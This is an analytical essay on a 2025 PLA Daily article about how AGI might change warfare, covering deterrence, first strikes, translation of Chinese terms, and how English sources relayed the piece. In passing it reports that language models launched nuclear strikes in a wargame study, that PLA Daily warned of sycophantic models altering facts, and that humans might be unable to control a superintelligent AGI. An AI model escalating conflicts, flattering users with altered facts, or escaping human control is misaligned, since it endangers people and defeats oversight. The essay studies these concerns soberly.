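On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily* published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考), an essay by Hu and Rong Ming, his colleague at the NDU's College of Joint Operations. The essay is about how war would change if machines matched or surpassed human intelligence. It ran on page 7, in the Military Forum section, as part of a column on intelligentized warfare that had reached more than 70 installments by April 2023.

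All five of the essay's headings are questions. Much of the text is also questions, or opinions that Rong and Hu attribute to other people, so an analyst citing Hu on AGI has to separate these from what he and Rong assert themselves.

### What Rong and Hu assert and what they ask

Rong and Hu write that many people regard large models and generative AI as merely "enabling" (赋能) technologies, which improve existing weapons but do not cause a military revolution. Rong and Hu reject this view for AGI. They expect AGI to react faster and know more than people, and to make autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against. They consider an indirect effect, the acceleration of science and technology in general, even more important. They conclude from these assertions that AGI must be a priority in future operations.

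Rong and Hu are more guarded about whether AGI would make war rarer. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars start because one side misjudges the other's strength or will, and some scholars infer that better information could end war. Rong and Hu agree that AGI would reduce miscalculation, but they argue that some wars have other causes, that AGI is itself unpredictable and opaque, and that nobody has practical experience with it. They expect an ever thicker "artificial intelligence fog", an allusion to Clausewitz's fog of war.

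The sentence about striking first is the one a hurried analyst could most easily misuse. According to that sentence, if AGI favors the attacker, the best defensive strategy becomes a first strike, which upsets the balance between offense and defense and makes war more likely. In context this describes a danger, but quoted without its ending it could pass for a Chinese doctrine of preemption. The sentence also comes shortly after "some scholars argue", and the English translation leaves it unclear where the scholars' opinion stops and the authors' begins.

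On deterrence, Rong and Hu mostly ask questions. A threat deters best when the enemy is sure it will be carried out, so a machine that acts quickly and without empathy might seem ideal. They ask whether a military can give AGI the authority to fire. Refusing, they write, would greatly weaken deterrence, but agreeing would place human life in the hands of machines that have no connection to it. They don't resolve the dilemma, and say only that the choice between a human in the loop and a human out of the loop needs deep thought. In 2017 Kania suspected a preference for taking humans out of the loop, and authors who shared it could easily have defended it here.

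Hu and Rong are even more tentative about supervision. They report the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and they mention unnamed research teams who believe that people may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI. Then they ask whether humans could really control a powerful AGI, and call this a question "worthy of deep reflection". They thought the possibility of losing control serious enough to put before an audience of officers, but it would be wrong to cite Hu for the claim that humans will lose control.

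Rong and Hu insist that AI must remain subject to human control and be "aligned" to human values. One reason they give is that people train AI and pass on their biases to it. Another is that people may misuse AI in a moment of passion or impulse, which the essay's English translator found a strange argument for leaving people in charge. The demand for control also fits poorly with the passage on supervision, since they are not sure anyone could exercise such control over AGI.

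Rong and Hu raise a question from Hu's own profession, whether wargame simulations could settle a war before it begins, but don't answer it directly. In *PLA Daily* in May 2020, Hu Jianwen (not Hu Xiaofeng) and Wang Keqiang had argued that war contains so much randomness that even a simulation without serious errors can differ widely from what happens. They recommended that officers use simulations to explore a problem rather than to forecast its outcome.

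Rong and Hu end by advising the PLA to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, study it so as not to fall behind, and strengthen oversight. They say its immediate concerns should be how to cooperate with AGI and how to guard against an adversary's AGI "surprise strike". The Chinese word, 突袭, is a military term for a sudden attack, so the translator takes the phrase to mean an attack that exploits AGI, not a rival's unexpected technical breakthrough.

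### AGI or general-purpose AI

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 combines 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). It can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which is software that does many jobs instead of one and which companies already sell. CSET's translator of Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* preferred "general-purpose" because of what Chinese writers usually mean by the term. Other CSET researchers write "AGI". For example, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes China's leading state-funded institutes as exploring alternative approaches to AGI.

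The difference is large when the term appears in a government plan. A plan to promote general-purpose AI may aim to get factories and hospitals to use existing models, while a plan to build AGI would commit the state to a technology with far greater strategic consequences.

Rong and Hu avoid most of this ambiguity by using the English letters "AGI" throughout. The editor's note above the essay gives the Chinese term with the acronym and describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. The translator infers from the acronym that Rong and Hu mean AGI in this stronger sense. The subject matter supports that reading, since the essay quotes Hinton on superior intelligence.

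Rong and Hu seem to use "AGI" in more than one sense, however. They call large language models "a representative form of AGI". They also attribute deepfakes and manipulated battlefield information to AGI, and say early signs of these had already appeared in recent conflicts. In these passages AGI seems to include systems that existed in January 2025. Elsewhere it is a future intelligence that may surpass people. They also assert that AGI is fundamentally incapable of grasping the practical side of war, which is hard to reconcile with the editor's definition. When they write that AGI must be a priority, they could therefore mean a future machine, the models of the time and their successors, or both.

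The column's editor, Ye Chaoyang, uses the Chinese term differently in an afterword. Ye writes that AI is developing from specialized AI to 通用人工智能, which the translator rendered as "general-purpose AI" because of the contrast with "specialized". Searching the page for only the Chinese term would therefore find Ye's words but miss the authors' argument.

### A newsletter and two translations

English readers first learned of the essay in March 2025, when Morris and Gao (2025) wrote a paragraph about it in *PLA Watch #1*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. They discuss only the passage on deterrence and name Rong and Hu only in a footnote, so few readers could have connected the essay with the PLA's best-known wargame designer.

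Morris and Gao's paraphrase changes the meaning of Rong and Hu's essay in places. Rong and Hu write that people have little experience with AGI and could easily overestimate an adversary's capabilities. Morris and Gao report this as a warning that weapons under AGI control "might miscalculate threats", which attributes the error to the machine rather than to people. They also change decisive execution to "rigid decision-making". They introduce the essay by saying that OpenAI's o3 model had intensified Chinese discussion of AGI, although Rong and Hu do not mention o3.

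Morris and Gao contrast the essay with a more optimistic article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, who think AI could strengthen deterrence by improving perception and signaling. They infer from the two texts that there is an ongoing debate within the PLA. Two articles are thin evidence for that, and the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Zhang and Du also worry about opaque models and about weapons that favor preemption.

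The newsletter also repeated a mistake about the source of a wargame study. Rong and Hu write that in research at Cornell University, large language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral posture. The study was "Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024), by researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution's wargaming initiative. They had posted it on a preprint server that Cornell hosts, which journalists often shortened to "Cornell University".

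Rong and Hu report the finding correctly. All five models in the study showed escalatory behavior, and some carried out nuclear strikes in a neutral role. But Rong and Hu attribute the study to the wrong university, Cornell, which suggests that they relied on press coverage rather than the paper. This is a little surprising, since one of them designs wargames. The press's error thus passed through *PLA Daily* and back to English readers, who could have mistaken the article for a second, independent report of a Cornell study.

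In January 2026 the specialist blog Red Dragon 1949 published a partial translation of Hu's essay. A complete annotated translation appeared on an online forum later that year. Its translator, who said the earlier version contained errors, used AI to produce the translation, edited the result, and gave the Chinese for many of the important terms in notes. Readers can therefore check, for instance, that 人在环内 and 人在环外 correspond closely to "in the loop" and "out of the loop".

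### Older warnings in the same newspaper

The translator presents the essay as evidence that people in the PLA were reasoning about AGI as a "profoundly abnormal technology" as early as January 2025. Many of its warnings are much older. On 7 May 2020, *PLA Daily* printed an article by Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei on controlling the risks of intelligentization, also on page 7 in the Military Forum section.

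Xu and Yang feared an arms race in which states would adopt unreliable AI because no great power dared to fall behind, and called this a prisoner's dilemma. They warned that human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear at every level from tactics to strategy. AI would also shorten the time an opponent had to respond, increasing the temptation to strike first. They expected AI weapons to spread easily, since software is hard to track, and compared the result to radioactive material scattered around the world.

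Rong and Hu repeat the concerns about an arms race, the spread of weapons and a first strike, although they attribute the last to a different cause, the advantage AGI gives an attacker. They add the possibility of a machine more intelligent than its supervisors. In 2020 Xu and Yang imagined people handing over too much authority, or having too little time to use it. A commander could in principle reverse a decision to hand over authority. But if the machine is more capable than the people supervising it, keeping formal authority may no longer be enough to control it.

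Between these two articles, the newspaper published many others on the subject. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read about 370 military theory articles that the newspaper had printed in 2023. He found that PLA writers acknowledged risks including bad data, loss of human control and unintended escalation. His study came out six days after Rong and Hu's essay, but the 2023 articles were enough to show that such concerns were common without it.

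On New Year's Eve 2024, three weeks before the essay, *PLA Daily* published a more reassuring article. According to The Week (2025), it said AI could not replace a human commander because AI is confined within predefined algorithmic boundaries and often lacks originality. Rong and Hu also want humans in control, but they report that language models can offer views of their own that are "not without originality". They see AI as more capable, which makes human control both more important and harder to guarantee.

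### How much weight the essay can bear

Hu's *PLA Daily* essay on AGI is futurism in the ordinary sense of the word, since it describes no program, budget or experiment, though Hu has unusually good technical credentials. The translator argues that when Hu writes about AGI in the newspaper, "it is not futurism", and supports this with his record. Besides his work on wargames, Hu has published more than ten monographs, and Xi Jinping personally signed the order for one of his military awards. By 2020 listeners had played his audio course on the science of war more than 33 million times. This record shows that the PLA honors Hu and that he has a large audience, but none of it concerns AGI.

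It is also unclear how much of the essay Hu wrote. Rong's name comes first, which by academic custom would make Rong the main author, though a newspaper may not follow that custom. Unlike an article under Hu's name alone, the essay shows only that he was willing to sign these views.

Publication in *PLA Daily* gives the essay some institutional weight, because editors check the newspaper's contents against military and Party positions. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, writes that nothing appears there without authorization. But he draws his conclusions from positions that the newspaper repeats over many years. Editors commit the PLA to very little by approving one page that consists mostly of questions.

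Lim also counted 2,513 articles in 2025 that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems, about seven a day, including this essay. In 153 articles that year, the writers explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations, up from 45 in 2018. Rong and Hu's insistence on human control is therefore conventional. Because Lim counted by keyword, his figures measure how often writers used certain phrases, not how many shared Rong and Hu's doubts about whether control would work.

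The translator acknowledges that the essay had no visible follow-up and describes later PLA writing as more concerned with procurement and the use of models such as DeepSeek. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) support this description in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, where they identify integration as the key to the PLA's goals. The risks discussed also became more practical. In June 2026, *PLA Daily* warned of models that alter facts to suit a user's biases, as Liu Zhen reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

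*PLA Daily* continued to use 赋能 ("enabling"), the word that Rong and Hu disputed. In its opening passage, the newspaper's *浅析AI赋能机理* ("A brief analysis of how AI enables", 2026) describes AI as "enabling" every stage of an operation and says that AI is profoundly changing the form of war. A writer can therefore use 赋能 without thinking that AI is a minor improvement. *PLA Daily* also continued to discuss loss of control. In September 2026, Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Science wrote there that autonomous systems out of control could escalate a conflict. He was concerned with autonomous systems in general and did not raise the prospect of a machine more intelligent than people.

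The lack of a public sequel is weak evidence about what the PLA discusses in private. New rules on online military information took effect in March 2025, and Morris and Gao expected them to reduce what outsiders could see. But the lack of a sequel is not evidence of a secret AGI effort either.

The translator's broadest claim is that it seems wrong to assume that China's "uppermost echelons" lack strategic thinking on AGI. This warning is reasonable, because the NDU answers to the Central Military Commission and trains the PLA's most senior commanders, so Rong and Hu teach people who will hold high office. But what professors write is not evidence of what the leaders think, and nothing in the essay indicates that any leader requested, read or acted on it.

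Hu's essay adds little to the argument over whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calls AGI a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning. The translator objects that Johnson relied heavily on policy documents containing 通用人工智能, a term that in many cases makes better sense as "general-purpose AI". China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 suggests a focus on adoption, with adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Varma (2026) reported in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* that Xi's instructions to the PLA in July 2026 concerned unmanned intelligent technologies and network information systems.

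One prominent skeptic, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, found little evidence of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top, but acknowledged that he could not see into the defense sector. Rong and Hu's essay offers a small view of that sector. They want the PLA to understand AGI, keep up with it and prepare for an enemy that uses it, but they do not propose that China build it first.
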